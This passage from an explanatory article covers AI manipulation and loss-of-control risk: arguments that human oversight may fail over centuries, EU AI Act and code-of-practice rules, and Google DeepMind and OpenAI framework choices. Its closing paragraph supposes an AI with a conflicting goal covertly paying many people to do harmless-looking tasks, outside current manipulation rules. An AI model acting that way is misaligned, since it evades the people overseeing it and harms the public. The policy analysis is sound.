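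Cappelen and colleagues are particularly doubtful about oversight because they consider thousands of years, over which small risks add up. If the chance of a fatal failure is 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one over a thousand years is 63%. Better safety technology could keep lowering the annual risk, but they expect new AI abilities to sometimes outpace it. In a reply to critics, they also questioned whether humans could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves. Such a long period makes permanent safety look very difficult, but it also gives people many chances to change course, provided they still have the power to do so.

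### Where the law and the companies draw the line

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans some manipulative AI. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques and distort people's behaviour so seriously that they make a decision they would not otherwise have made, one that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It applies even if the distortion is not the objective. It also covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban would be easier to apply to a chatbot that talks a lonely user out of his savings than to a slow political campaign, where it would be hard to show which decision changed and whom it harmed.

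The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closer to the argument about catastrophe. It calls for developers of the most advanced models to assess four major risks, including harmful manipulation and loss of control. Its description of manipulation mentions both large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but the legal duties behind it have applied since August 2025. Under the AI Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

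Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, the model in the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, had not reached it. The threshold covers misuse, so it does not directly address a model with a conflicting goal of its own.

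OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Persuasion had been one of four risk categories in the first version, in 2023. The company said it would address it in other ways, such as rules for how its models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework tracks only risks that meet several conditions, including that the harm would be immediate or impossible to undo. Whether persuasion belongs in the framework therefore depends largely on premise 6. The experiments in which AI beat expert persuaders came after the removal, but they measured how much people were persuaded, not whether the resulting harm could be undone.

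None of these rules on manipulation clearly covers an AI that pays a thousand people to do harmless-looking tasks, because the AI might not distort anyone's beliefs or harm the people it pays. The EU code's separate category for loss of control comes closest to covering this case.
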